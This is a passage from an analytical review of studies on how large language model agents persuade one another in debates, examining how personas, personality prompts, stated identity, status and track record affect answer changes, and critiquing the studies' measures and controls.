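In about half to two-thirds of the answer changes during debate, the model already preferred the new answer before it had written any reasons. The researchers then tested Qwen with other text inserted between the peers' messages and the forced answer. Filler made little difference, so the amount of text did not explain the result. When they inserted reasoning Qwen had written about a different question, the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43 points to under 5.

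The reasons an agent gives for changing its mind are therefore poor evidence of what changed it. The timing doesn't settle whether the peer's argument was responsible, because the agent had already read both the peer's answer and its reasoning when the researchers forced a choice. Batra and colleagues tested only small models with one debate format and English questions, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

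### Similar wording and shared positions

Some researchers measure agreement from what the agents write instead of asking them to choose an answer. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, had two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct debate 362 topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. One copy played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist, and a third agent moderated.

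To compare their final statements, Reza used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two statements, their cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching numbers, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

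The average similarity was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza concludes that the agents tended strongly to seek consensus without being told to. But statements on the same topic are similar even when they take opposite sides. For example, "Airport security checks waste public money and should be abolished" needs only one more word, "not", to oppose abolition.

In one of Reza's debates, about whether film critics judge films by ideology, the similarity fell from 0.793 after the first round to 0.770 after the third. Reza presents this debate as an example of polarisation and a breakdown of consensus, but its final score is only 0.11 below the average of 0.88 for all three-round debates. A reader can't tell how much agreement 0.88 represents without knowing how similar two opposed statements on one topic usually are.

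Scores do vary with the setup. When Reza assigned contrarian personas to two copies of another model, gpt-oss-20B, many debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. But these debates differed from the others in model, persona and length, so they cannot provide the missing baseline. A better baseline would be the similarity between statements the same model writes for opposite sides of each topic. Asking both agents a fixed question at the end of the debate would be simpler still.

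### What agents report and which answers they keep

Qian asked the agents the same question at every turn and recorded how strongly they said they agreed. The study used 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on political and social issues. One was whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl.

The agents worked in three kinds of committee. In one, all members were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra. Another combined three models from the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. The third combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two open-weight models from other developers. Each member first answered alone, choosing one of the survey's options and writing a paragraph to support it. Members then replied to one another, either in pairs for four turns or in groups of three for five turns.

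At each turn, a program gave the speaker friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. The friendly version told the speaker to look for common ground and concede good points. The hostile version told it to stress-test positions and not to agree without a substantive reason. The neutral version added nothing about tone. The speaker then wrote a reply that the other members could see and privately reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering, which option it now chose and why.

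Qian then analysed these debates in five layers. The ranges in the table run across the different committees.

| Layer | How Qian measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | Speaker's own label, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | "Strongly agree" in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, 64.7–92.4% under neutral and 9.5–19.3% under hostile |
| Agreement in the text | Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled replies without seeing the speaker's label or instructions | Same label as the speaker's in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
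| Change at one turn | Speaker's option compared with its previous one, in pairs | Option changed in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
| Strength of position | Option probabilities, and a rating of the speaker's earlier statement, for the two open-weight models | Probabilities hardly moved; one model rated its earlier statement lower after disagreement |
| Change over the whole debate | Last option compared with the first | Option unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

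The instructions thus had a large effect on reported agreement, but very few options changed. Gemini usually found the same level of agreement in the text, so the reports reflected what the replies said. One of the researchers checked Gemini's labels for 50 replies and agreed with 43 of the labels.

Agents can agree on the question while disagreeing with each other's messages. In one debate about university education, Terra and Inkling both started at "completely disagree". Under hostile instructions, Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its statement but did not change its answer. A measure based on tone would record a dispute, and one based on wording would record a change, although both agents gave the same answer throughout.

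When agents changed their option, they had usually conceded first. In pairs, after a peer had leaned towards disagreement, agents that then strongly agreed with the peer changed their option in 100 per cent of cases in the same-model and same-family committees and in 55 per cent in the mixed one, though each of these figures is based on 20 cases or fewer. Agents that continued to lean towards disagreement changed their option in at most 3.1 per cent of cases. The agents chose their own labels, so these figures show which statements accompany a change but not what caused it.

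For the fourth layer, Qian looked for changes in probability too small to affect the chosen option. Qwen and Inkling assigned an average probability above 90 per cent to the option they already held, and this figure barely moved between later turns. On the first turn, Qwen's probability for its chosen option jumped from 46 to 93 per cent once its own initial answer was in the prompt. Qian excluded that turn because the jump came simply from having stated an answer.

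The same effect may explain a result from the moral debates. Liu and colleagues found that the log probability of an agent's chosen rating rose from around −0.3 before the debate to −0.01 at the end, which is a rise in probability from about 74 to 99 per cent. This happened whether or not the agent had changed its rating. Their prompts contained the full debate so far, including the agent's own earlier ratings, so the arguments may not have caused the increase.

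Qian also measured how far a message weakened an agent's support for its own earlier statement. The model rated that statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), once after the peer's actual message and once after neutral filler of similar length. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of rating *k*, the expected rating is μ = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*), and the effect of the argument is

change = μ(after argument) − μ(after filler)

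When both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's expected rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's was only 0.13 lower after the argument. The arguments weakened Qwen's support for its earlier statement without changing its preferred option, so the effect would not show up in a count of conversions. The filler comparison makes this better evidence of influence than the changed options, which Qian did not compare with a reflection control.

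Open disagreement made recipients only slightly more likely to change their option. In a further test with the mixed committee, Qian privately told one member to oppose the message it was answering. Compared with the original debates, the share of recipients whose replies leaned towards disagreement rose from 26 to 76 per cent, while the share that changed their option rose from 6.4 to 7.7 per cent.

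Qian had every pair debate, including pairs that started on the same option and so had no rival answer to adopt, whereas Liu and colleagues selected pairs whose ratings conflicted. Qian's low rates of about 5 per cent therefore don't measure how often agents win over opponents that disagree with them. If only one agent in five had faced an opponent with a different option, and only those agents had changed, an overall rate of 5 per cent would mean that 25 per cent of them changed. To calculate a conversion rate from Qian's debates, a researcher would have to keep only the pairs that started on different options and count how often one agent ended on the option the other had started with.

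## Testing whether personality and political outlook win debates

Liu and colleagues ran debates in which the agents always started out disagreeing. They varied the agents' age, gender, country, social class, political outlook and personality together, and looked for traits associated with winning.

### Five hundred personas and 131 quarrels

The quarrels come from a published collection of posts to the Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used. Liu and colleagues kept 131 stories about relationships that had split human readers evenly, with more than five blaming the narrator and the same number blaming the others. GPT-4o then rewrote each story as a first-person account of about 200 words.

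Each persona combined one of five ages (20 to 60), three genders, six countries (Brazil, China, France, India, Nigeria and the United States), three social classes, four political outlooks and ten personality profiles. Each outlook is economically left or right and either libertarian or authoritarian. Each personality profile sets one Big Five trait high or low and leaves the other four neutral. These options allow 10,800 personas, and the researchers drew 500 at random.

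Each persona first rated the quarrels on its own. For each quarrel, the researchers then randomly picked ten pairs of personas that disagreed, for a total of 1,310 debates per model. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Newer models have since surpassed all four.

There are many debates in total but not many per trait. With two agents in each debate and ten personality profiles, each profile appears about 260 times per model. Even if all debates were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of eight percentage points between two profiles. The self-alignment rate has an even wider margin of error because it leaves out debates without consensus. The researchers tested whether the groups on each dimension differed by more than chance and found the strongest effects for political outlook and personality.

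At each turn, each agent's prompt included its opponent's response but not its opponent's persona. A persona could therefore affect the result only through what the agent wrote and how readily it changed its answer. The study does not test how a reader reacts to a stated identity, unlike experiments that attach race and gender labels to a fixed text.

### Where each persona started

Personas affected the ratings models gave before any debate. The human readers' average was 3, the neutral point, by construction. In GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, every group of personas averaged below 3, so they blamed the narrator more than people had. Qwen3 did not show this tendency.

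Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most. Personas high in openness or agreeableness assigned less blame, and those high in conscientiousness assigned more. Older personas were slightly harsher than younger ones, men harsher than women and non-binary people, and Chinese personas harsher than French ones. Social class made no significant difference.

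The researchers also scored how much each persona relied on the six kinds of moral value in moral foundations theory, a framework from psychology. Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberal personas gave more to care and fairness.

These differences make the results of the debates that followed harder to interpret. The personas chose their own sides, so libertarian-left personas more often defended the narrator and authoritarian-right personas more often attacked the narrator. If one side is easier to argue or the model already leans towards it, the personas that usually take that side will win more often without arguing any better.

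### Which personas won

The second version of the paper reports three outcomes: the consensus rate, the self-alignment rate and the number of turns needed to agree.

| Dimension | What Liu and colleagues report in the second version |
|---|---|
| Political outlook | Libertarian personas reached consensus most often. Authoritarian personas reached it less often and took longer. |
| Personality, consensus | High openness, high agreeableness and high conscientiousness went with more consensus. |
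| Personality, self-alignment | Low openness, low agreeableness and low extraversion went with more self-alignment. |
| Age | Personas aged 40 were less effective than those aged 20 or 60. |
| Gender | Male personas were more persuasive. Non-binary personas agreed in the fewest turns. |
| Country | Brazilian and French personas did better, Indian ones worse. |
| Social class | Middle-class personas did better than upper- or lower-class ones. |

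The findings were broadly consistent across GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, but Qwen3 differed notably, so none of these results holds for language models in general.

The paper's summaries are also inconsistent about which personas were effective. In one, the libertarian left is especially self-aligned, while in another the libertarian right stands out for combining high consensus with self-alignment. A third passage links high openness, agreeableness and extraversion to success on "persuasion metrics", although personas low in those traits had higher self-alignment. These passages are consistent only if "success" means consensus in one place and self-alignment in another.

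The claims about confidence have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues write that libertarian-left personas were the most confident and that authoritarian-right personas did poorly. In their table, the average log probability of the first rating is −0.30 for the libertarian left and −0.22 for the authoritarian right, or roughly 74 and 80 per cent. Both groups finished at −0.01, so the libertarian left gained more confidence during the debate because it started with less.

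The researchers draw parallels with human psychology, citing, for example, work suggesting that open and agreeable people argue more flexibly and that men show more confidence when persuading. These parallels only weakly support the findings. A model trained on human writing has learned common beliefs about men, conservatives and the middle class, so it can reproduce a stereotype whether or not it is true. The explanation for open and agreeable people also fits only the consensus results; the self-alignment results show the opposite pattern.

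### Two definitions of winning

The first version of the paper counted a win for any agent that ended on its starting answer, even if its opponent still disagreed. On that measure, libertarian-left personas did well and personas with low agreeableness did badly. The second version counts only debates that end in consensus. In those debates, low agreeableness is associated with more self-alignment.

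It is tempting to blame the new definition for the reversal, but the arithmetic makes that unlikely. Here is an invented example with 100 debates for each persona:

| | Disagreeable persona | Agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|
| Debates ending in agreement | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, on the persona's starting answer | 30 | 40 |
| Debates without agreement | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, persona kept its starting answer | 45 | 18 |
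| Win rate, first definition | 75% | 58% |
| Self-alignment rate, second definition | 60% | 50% |

The disagreeable persona leads on both measures. Its lead is larger on the first, which also gives credit for debates that end without agreement. It would fall behind on that measure only if it abandoned its starting answer in nearly half of those debates, which would be surprising because it rarely gives way in the others.

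The researchers also added models between the two versions, which probably contributed to the reversal because models differ in how they play a disagreeable character. Nobody can tell how much of the reversal comes from the definition and how much from the models without computing both measures on the same debates.

### What a trait prompt contains

Liu and colleagues assigned personality traits using paragraphs from earlier work on inducing personality in models. These paragraphs describe more than the traits. The one for high openness mentions imagination, art and adventure, but also includes "your views are liberal". The one for low openness describes a person with conservative views and not much intellect who dislikes being challenged.

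The openness comparison is therefore partly a second test of political outlook. The researchers combined attributes at random, so an authoritarian-right persona could also be told that its views are liberal, which contradicts its assigned outlook. The low-openness paragraph is also longer, at about 130 words against fewer than 50 for high openness.

In ordinary psychology, low agreeableness covers people who are blunt, competitive or sceptical, but the low-agreeableness prompt describes someone immoral, selfish, arrogant and willing to take advantage of others. An agent playing that character might keep its answer because it is disagreeable, because it doesn't care who was wronged, or because arrogant people don't admit mistakes. The high-agreeableness description includes always putting others before oneself, which is close to an instruction to concede.

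One result follows less directly from the wording. The low-extraversion paragraph describes the agent as passive and submissive, so these personas ought to give in, but they were more self-aligned than the outgoing ones. Perhaps the parts about taking life seriously and taking time over decisions influenced the models more, but that is a guess, and testing it would require removing one sentence at a time.

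A cleaner experiment would test each trait with several different paragraphs, matched in length, that don't mention politics, intelligence or morality. If low agreeableness were associated with winning for every paragraph, the trait itself would be more likely to be the cause.

### Appeals to credibility, emotion and reasoning

The ethos, pathos and logos scores for the first and last responses give some idea of how each persona argued:

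| Persona group | Ethos, first → last | Pathos, first → last | Logos, first → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 2.58 → 2.38 | 3.22 → 3.03 | 3.32 → 3.23 |
| Libertarian right | 2.52 → 2.30 | 2.81 → 2.55 | 3.52 → 3.41 |
| Authoritarian left | 2.61 → 2.50 | 3.13 → 2.87 | 3.34 → 3.26 |
| Authoritarian right | 2.64 → 2.57 | 2.84 → 2.56 | 3.42 → 3.41 |
| High openness | 2.73 → 2.55 | 3.14 → 2.99 | 3.38 → 3.41 |
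| Low openness | 2.72 → 2.66 | 2.77 → 2.43 | 3.40 → 3.40 |
| High conscientiousness | 2.94 → 2.95 | 2.78 → 2.56 | 3.67 → 3.54 |
| Low conscientiousness | 2.33 → 2.10 | 3.15 → 2.87 | 3.09 → 3.04 |
| High agreeableness | 2.93 → 2.96 | 3.43 → 3.40 | 3.30 → 3.06 |
| Low agreeableness | 1.95 → 1.50 | 2.69 → 2.27 | 3.43 → 3.22 |

Reasoning scored highest for most groups. The paper reports that authoritarian personas relied more on ethos, but their ethos scores in first responses were at most 0.12 points above those of the libertarians. Emotion scores differed more clearly, and the difference followed the economic scale. In their first responses, both left-wing groups scored above 3.1 and both right-wing groups scored below 2.9.

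Low-agreeableness personas had the lowest ethos and pathos scores of the ten personality profiles, but in the second version of the paper they were among the more self-aligned. So an agent could end on its own answer without sounding trustworthy or warm, and refusing to change its answer may have mattered more than any appeal.

Scores for all three appeals generally fell between the first response and the last, and pathos fell most. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards more tempered argument, but the task had also changed from a 250-word assessment of the quarrel to a 200-word reply to an opponent. Some of the last responses also came from agents that had just agreed and were explaining why, so they had nobody left to persuade.

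### Whether agents display the traits they receive

If an agent ignores its assigned trait, the trait can't explain who won. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, had pairs of agents debate 100 controversial topics, such as whether a cashless society is beneficial. They assigned each agent a high or low level of all five traits, in 20 random combinations, and told it not to mention the traits. Other models then guessed the levels from the conversation, which was presented as written by people.

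These are the guesses of GPT-4o for debates between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each cell gives the figures for the two participants.

| Trait | Recognised when assigned high (%) | Recognised when assigned low (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 97.1 and 99.7 | 57.1 and 38.9 |
| Openness | 98.4 and 99.5 | 30.9 and 15.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 97.1 and 97.6 | 12.8 and 11.0 |
| Extraversion | 63.1 and 63.2 | 92.2 and 86.7 |
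| Neuroticism | 31.4 and 28.9 | 96.6 and 97.0 |

The high figures in the first column overstate how well GPT-4o recognised the traits. A judge that called everybody conscientious would score 100 per cent in that column and 0 in the second, and GPT-4o came close to doing this. The average of the two columns is about 55 per cent for conscientiousness, where guessing would give 50. For agreeableness and extraversion the average is between 69 and 78 per cent, so these two traits were the easiest to recognise.

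Either the agents sounded agreeable, curious, diligent and calm whatever their instructions, or the judge read any orderly argument that way. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 1,000 human essays with known traits, but the people who checked a sample of the debates did not label the traits as high or low, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

They also do not show whether a trait fades as a debate goes on, because Bhandari and colleagues repeated the traits in the prompt at every turn and the judges rated whole conversations. To measure fading, a researcher would state the persona once and score each turn separately.

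In the moral debates, the appeals offer some indirect evidence that the agents did not drift back to the model's usual manner. Between the first and last responses, the difference in ethos between high- and low-agreeableness personas grew from 0.98 to 1.46 points, and the difference in pathos from 0.74 to 1.13. Drift should have shrunk those differences. Liu and colleagues also repeated the persona at every turn and described each trait at length, which gave their agents more guidance than a one-word level would.

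### Changing the agreeableness of one side

Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a trait, because they kept the models and questions the same and changed only the instructions. The strong agent spoke after two weak ones, an order that gives it less influence than speaking first. They gave a personality instruction to either the strong agent or both weak agents, and none to the other side.

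An agent with low agreeableness had to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and resist changing its answer unless it saw strong counter-evidence. An agent with high agreeableness had to accommodate the others and favour compromise when disagreement persisted. Agents with high extraversion had to argue confidently and assertively, and those with low extraversion had to argue cautiously.

Without personality instructions, the influence share was 58.8 per cent and accuracy was 66.4 per cent. The table gives the changes from these baselines in percentage points. All figures are averages over the ten teams and four benchmarks.

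| Instruction | Strong agent's influence share | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, low agreeableness | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent, high agreeableness | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents, low agreeableness | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak agents, high agreeableness | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong agent, high extraversion | −3.04 | −2.21 |
| Strong agent, low extraversion | −4.14 | −2.53 |
| Weak agents, high extraversion | +3.92 | +0.09 |
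| Weak agents, low extraversion | +3.94 | +0.78 |

The less agreeable side gained influence in all four agreeableness conditions. Accuracy rose most when only the strong agent was disagreeable. The personality instructions hardly changed how well the models did alone, so these changes came from the debate. Average accuracy alone was between 46.4 and 47.4 per cent in every condition.

Giving the strong agent more influence did not always make the team more accurate. When the researchers also made the weak agents agreeable, the strong agent's share of influence rose further, from 68.4 to 71.4 per cent, but the team's accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 per cent. Weak agents are sometimes right, and the team loses their correct answers if they always defer.

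A team gains more from a stubborn member when that member is better at the task. On the three benchmarks other than the algebra problems, the gain averaged across individual teams was 3.7 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the strong agent and 1.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 53 per cent.

Agents with high extraversion generally wrote longer justifications than those with low extraversion, but they weren't consistently more or less influential. Agreeableness had no consistent effect on length, so disagreeable agents didn't win by writing more.

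In the extraversion rows, however, whichever side received the instruction lost three or four points of influence, whether the level was high or low. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. Both instructions mention how to express a changed answer "when you choose to revise", which may have encouraged revision. Alternatively, any personality instruction may have this effect, since the comparison agents received none.

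Agreeableness may therefore have contributed nothing when the weak agents were made highly agreeable, since this shifted 3.76 points of influence to the strong agent, almost exactly as much as either extraversion instruction did. For a strong agent, low agreeableness raised influence while both extraversion instructions lowered it, so the effect of low agreeableness may be larger than the table suggests. A comparison run with all five traits set to neutral would show how much agreeableness itself contributed.

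The instructions also come close to prescribing the outcome, because an agent told to resist updating will update less, whatever the trait is called. Xu and colleagues therefore tried a simpler prompt that told the agent to assume high or low agreeableness and let that trait influence its behaviour naturally. They tested this prompt on one team, which had Gemini 3 Flash as the strong agent alongside two copies of GPT-4o mini.

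The effect went in the same direction but was much smaller. Gemini's influence share was 82.7 per cent with low agreeableness and 78.6 with high, a difference of about four points. With the explicit instructions, the same team had shown a difference of 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA Diamond. Most of the effect seems to come from telling the agent how to treat its answer rather than from naming the trait.

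The gain in accuracy also disappears. With the simple prompt, a disagreeable Gemini gave the team its best accuracy among the eight personality conditions, 74.2 per cent, but the same team averaged 74.4 per cent over the four benchmarks without any personality prompt.

### Holding firm and convincing the opponent

A debate can end on an agent's starting answer because its arguments persuaded the opponent or because it held out against an opponent that would have yielded anyway. A small calculation shows how far stubbornness alone can go. It assumes that arguments have no effect on the agents. At each turn, a stubborn agent has a 10 per cent chance of adopting its opponent's answer, and a yielding agent has a 30 per cent chance. Each agent has five turns, and the debate stops at the first agreement.

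| Pair | Debates ending in agreement | Agreements on the stubborn agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two yielding agents | 97% | – |
| One of each | 90% | 77% |
| Two stubborn agents | 65% | – |

The 77 per cent is an average over both speaking orders. Yielding agents reach more agreements, while stubborn agents get more of their agreements on their own terms. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern, with personas high in openness and agreeableness reaching more consensus and personas low in these traits being more self-aligned. A difference in persuasive skill is therefore not needed to explain those results.

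The libertarian personas are harder to explain this way. If they reached consensus more often and also kept their own answer in more of those agreements, their opponents must have yielded unusually often, possibly because the libertarian personas made better arguments.

The opponents may also have drifted back to the model's own view. Without a persona, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.86, higher than any group of personas and closest to the libertarian left, so an opponent that gradually dropped its persona would move towards the libertarian-left answer without being persuaded. But Llama's average without a persona was 2.61, below that of the personas, so drift should have helped the harsher authoritarian personas. Since the researchers describe the results for the two models as consistent, drift is at best part of the explanation. Splitting the results by starting side would show whether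 libertarian personas also win when they blame the narrator.

In the teams that Xu and colleagues studied, the strong agent had one vote of three, so it could not win just by keeping its answer. At least one weak agent had to give the same answer. The two weak agents had a majority and could win by refusing to change their answers. When low agreeableness raised the strong agent's influence share, other agents must have ended on its answer more often.

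The question about machine keys shows how firmness can lead to persuasion. With low agreeableness, the strong agent no longer copied the weak agents' wrong answer. It kept its correct answer, the diameter of the shaft, and objected that the thickness of the key results from the choice rather than being the basis for it. Both weak agents adopted its answer in the second round and kept it to the end.

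Firmness mattered here because it kept an answer in the debate long enough for the other agents to read it. The transcript cannot show whether the objection then persuaded them or seeing a different answer was enough. The instruction for low agreeableness told the agent both to challenge the others and to resist updating. To separate these effects, a researcher could tell some agents only to challenge and others only to resist, then compare how often the weak agents change their answers.

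## Testing whether the speaker's stated identity, status or record wins debates

A persona can change what an agent writes and, if other agents know about it, how they react to the same words. Liu and colleagues hid each agent's persona from its opponent, so the second effect played no part in their results.

To measure the second effect alone, researchers write the messages in advance and change only the description of the speaker. In the wedding quarrel, the target could read "he excluded her partner first, so her absence was a response" as the words of a man in one run and of a woman in another. The story, the message and the target's starting answer stay the same. If the target changes its answer more often in one version over many such pairs of runs, the description of the speaker caused the difference.

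### Gender and race labels on identical messages

Li, Liu and Feng used this method in *From Single to Societal* (2025) with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded. Their agents discussed 455 graduate-level science questions and 854 claims on political, ethical and social issues, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. The researchers dropped science questions that all the models consistently got right or wrong, and claims that explicitly involved gender or race.

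In the basic experiment, one agent had a persona such as "woman" or "Asian", and the other, the default agent, had none. Both started from pre-written responses that disagreed. On the science questions, the agent with the persona started with the correct answer in half of the runs and a wrong one in the other half. On the claims, the researchers swapped support and opposition in the same way. They then calculated two scores for each persona *p* over *N* cases:

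trustworthiness *T*(*p*) = (cases in which the default agent adopts the persona agent's position) / *N*

insistence *I*(*p*) = 1 − (cases in which the persona agent adopts the default agent's position) / *N*

Only the trustworthiness score measures how an agent responds to a labelled message. The insistence score measures how a persona changes the agent that adopts it, because that agent makes the decision and is instructed to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities".

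The highest- and lowest-scoring personas differed on average by 6.7 percentage points in trustworthiness and 4.7 in insistence. The table gives some of the trustworthiness scores in per cent.

| Task and model | No persona | Man | Woman | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.5 | 86.8 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Science, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8 | 43.6 | 52.9 | 46.1 | 54.5 |
| Science, DeepSeek-V3 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
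| Claims, GPT-4o | 67.9 | 71.6 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 77.5 |
| Claims, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 | 47.5 |
| Claims, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 72.5 | 82.1 |

White personas scored lowest of the four racial personas in every row. Male personas scored lowest of the five gender personas in four rows, but they scored highest with DeepSeek on science questions.

Compared with the scores without a persona, calling the speaker Black raised the score on the claims by 7 to 10 points, while calling it White lowered it by only 1.5 to 4 points. Most of the gap therefore came from extra agreement with Black personas, which makes Li and colleagues' comparison of this pattern to the public's growing distrust of elites less convincing. Training that discourages prejudice could produce that extra agreement, but the experiment cannot test this.

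The gaps also depend on the model and task. The average gap between racial personas was 11.6 points on the claims and 5.3 on the science questions. On the science questions, the gap between gender personas was 10.8 points for Gemini, 1.3 for GPT-4o and 2.6 for DeepSeek. The highest and lowest of five scores will differ somewhat even if the labels have no effect, and with 910 runs per persona, gaps of one to three points could be chance. On the claims, the largest gaps were statistically significant in all three models, but the researchers had told targets to state a position without justifying it, because Gemini and DeepSeek otherwise rarely changed position after one message.

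The paper's summary also describes men and White people as less insistent, which fits the results on the science questions better than those on the claims. On the claims, Gemini's White personas were the most insistent racial group, at 69.1 per cent, and male personas were slightly more insistent than female ones in both GPT-4o and Gemini.

When both agents had personas, they usually agreed more with a speaker who shared theirs. The largest difference was in Gemini's debates about the claims, where agents adopted the other's position in 46.0 per cent of cases when both had the same race, compared with 33.7 per cent across all racial pairings. Gemini showed no such preference on science questions, where the rates were 58.0 per cent within the same race and 60.5 per cent overall.

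In five-round debates, Black personas persuaded White ones more often than the reverse, by nearly ten percentage points with GPT-4o and Gemini and by 24 with DeepSeek. These gaps don't isolate the effect of the speaker's stated race, because the persuaders wrote new arguments after the first round and because reversing the roles changes the target's race as well as the speaker's.

The advantage could reverse in larger groups. When two Gemini agents agreed on a science question, they were right in 67.3 per cent of cases if the Black persona had started with the correct answer, and in 50.5 per cent if the White persona had. In groups of four, with two agents on each side, they were right in 58.5 per cent of cases if the Black personas had started with the correct answer, and in 68.4 per cent if the White personas had.

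### Roles with more and less power

Status can affect both how a speaker writes and how others respond. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) studied the two effects together in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* They used 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, bishop and priest, and head chef and sous chef. Each role had several more detailed personas, such as a teacher who likes to teach mathematics in creative ways.

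The conversations began with two turns from a collection of persuasive dialogues. The agents then wrote their own messages, for up to 15 turns. The persuader had the higher status in one condition and the lower status in the other. GPT-5 judged from the transcript whether the persuader had succeeded, and human annotators agreed with about 80 per cent of its verdicts in a sample.

| Model | Success with lower status (%) | Success with higher status (%) | Gap (points) |
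|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 2.5 |

Higher status helped in every model, and generally more in the small ones. In the Llama family, the advantage fell from 6.1 points with 8 billion parameters to 1.6 points with 70 billion. In a separate comparison of Mistral models, it fell only from 4.1 points with 7 billion parameters to 3.3 points with 24 billion.

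Vijjini and colleagues report that the effect of status fades during a conversation, but only slightly. Between turns 5 and 15, the gap in success rates between high- and low-status persuaders narrowed from 5.9 to 5.1 points for Qwen, from 6.1 to 5.7 for the small Llama model and from 2.9 to 2.8 for GPT-5. Both groups' success rates also fell, so the high-status persuaders' relative advantage hardly changed.

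The researchers also tried to remove the effect by explaining it in the instructions and asking the models to avoid it. With GPT-5, the instruction stopped almost all persuasion. Success rates fell to 1.6 per cent for low-status persuaders and 1.8 per cent for high-status ones, so the gap shrank from 2.5 to 0.2 points. The two smaller models kept gaps of more than four points.

These results don't show whether targets deferred to the title or whether high-status agents wrote more persuasive messages. Status changed how some models wrote. In separate conversations about shared tasks, GPT-4.1's high-status speakers used words like "we" more often and words like "I" less often than its low-status speakers. In the persuasion experiments, the target's role also changed with the persuader's, because a high-status persuader always faced a low-status target.

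To separate these influences, a researcher could give every message to a target with no role and vary the author and the label independently. The success rates in this example are invented:

| | Labelled "principal" | Labelled "teacher" |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by a principal persona | 31% | 27% |
| Text written by a teacher persona | 28% | 24% |

Labelling a text as a principal's rather than a teacher's adds four points, regardless of who wrote it. Text that a principal actually wrote gains three points over a teacher's under either label. A study that compared only correctly labelled texts would find a seven-point gap but could not separate the effect of the label from that of the writing.

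Status may also make an agent less willing to change its position. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) paired an agent called "General Public" with one given a title such as "Judge", "Mentor" or "Expert" to discuss which of two texts was better. The first agent's choices generally moved towards the titled agent's initial choice during the conversation. With DeepSeek R1 on one set of texts, agreement with the "Expert" rose from 82.5 per cent at the first turn to 92.5 per cent at the fourth. The researchers attribute the titles' influence to titled agents keeping their positions while the others were flexible. The rise alone is weak evidence of deference, since two agents without titles might also converge.

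### A title and a track record in the same sentence

In a test separate from their debates, Batra and colleagues kept a peer's message fixed and varied two details about its author. The model read a question, its own earlier response and one response from a peer that argued for a different answer. The researchers briefly described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". They then made the model answer immediately and measured how far each description moved the adoption margin towards the peer's answer.

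They report the changes in logits, which are natural logarithms of odds. For example, a change of 0.560 multiplies the odds of the peer's answer against the model's own by e^0.560, or about 1.75. If the two answers were equally probable before, the peer's answer now has 64 per cent of their combined probability.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
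| Poor record → strong record, for a member of the public | +0.560 | +0.876 | +1.905 |
| Member of the public → professor, with unknown record | +0.077 | +0.011 | +0.793 |
| No description → professor with a poor record | −0.203 | −0.985 | −0.966 |

The record mattered more than the title in all three models. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. When a peer had a poor record, calling it a professor made practically no difference to its influence in Qwen and reduced its influence in Llama and Gemma.

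The first two rows come from 300 questions per model. The researchers ran each model on both descriptions and copied its last-layer internal state, just before the answer, from one run into the other. That state determines the answer's probabilities, so the result amounts to the difference in those probabilities between the two prompts.

The comparison favours the record because it runs from poor to strong, while the status comparison runs only from ordinary to high. A speaker known to be unqualified would be a closer counterpart to one with a poor record. Batra and colleagues did scale the differences that record and status made to the model's internal state to equal size. The record still had 3.7 times the effect of status in Qwen and 14.3 times in Llama, but only 1.4 times in Gemma. The Gemma result therefore gives little support to the idea that titles are unimportant.

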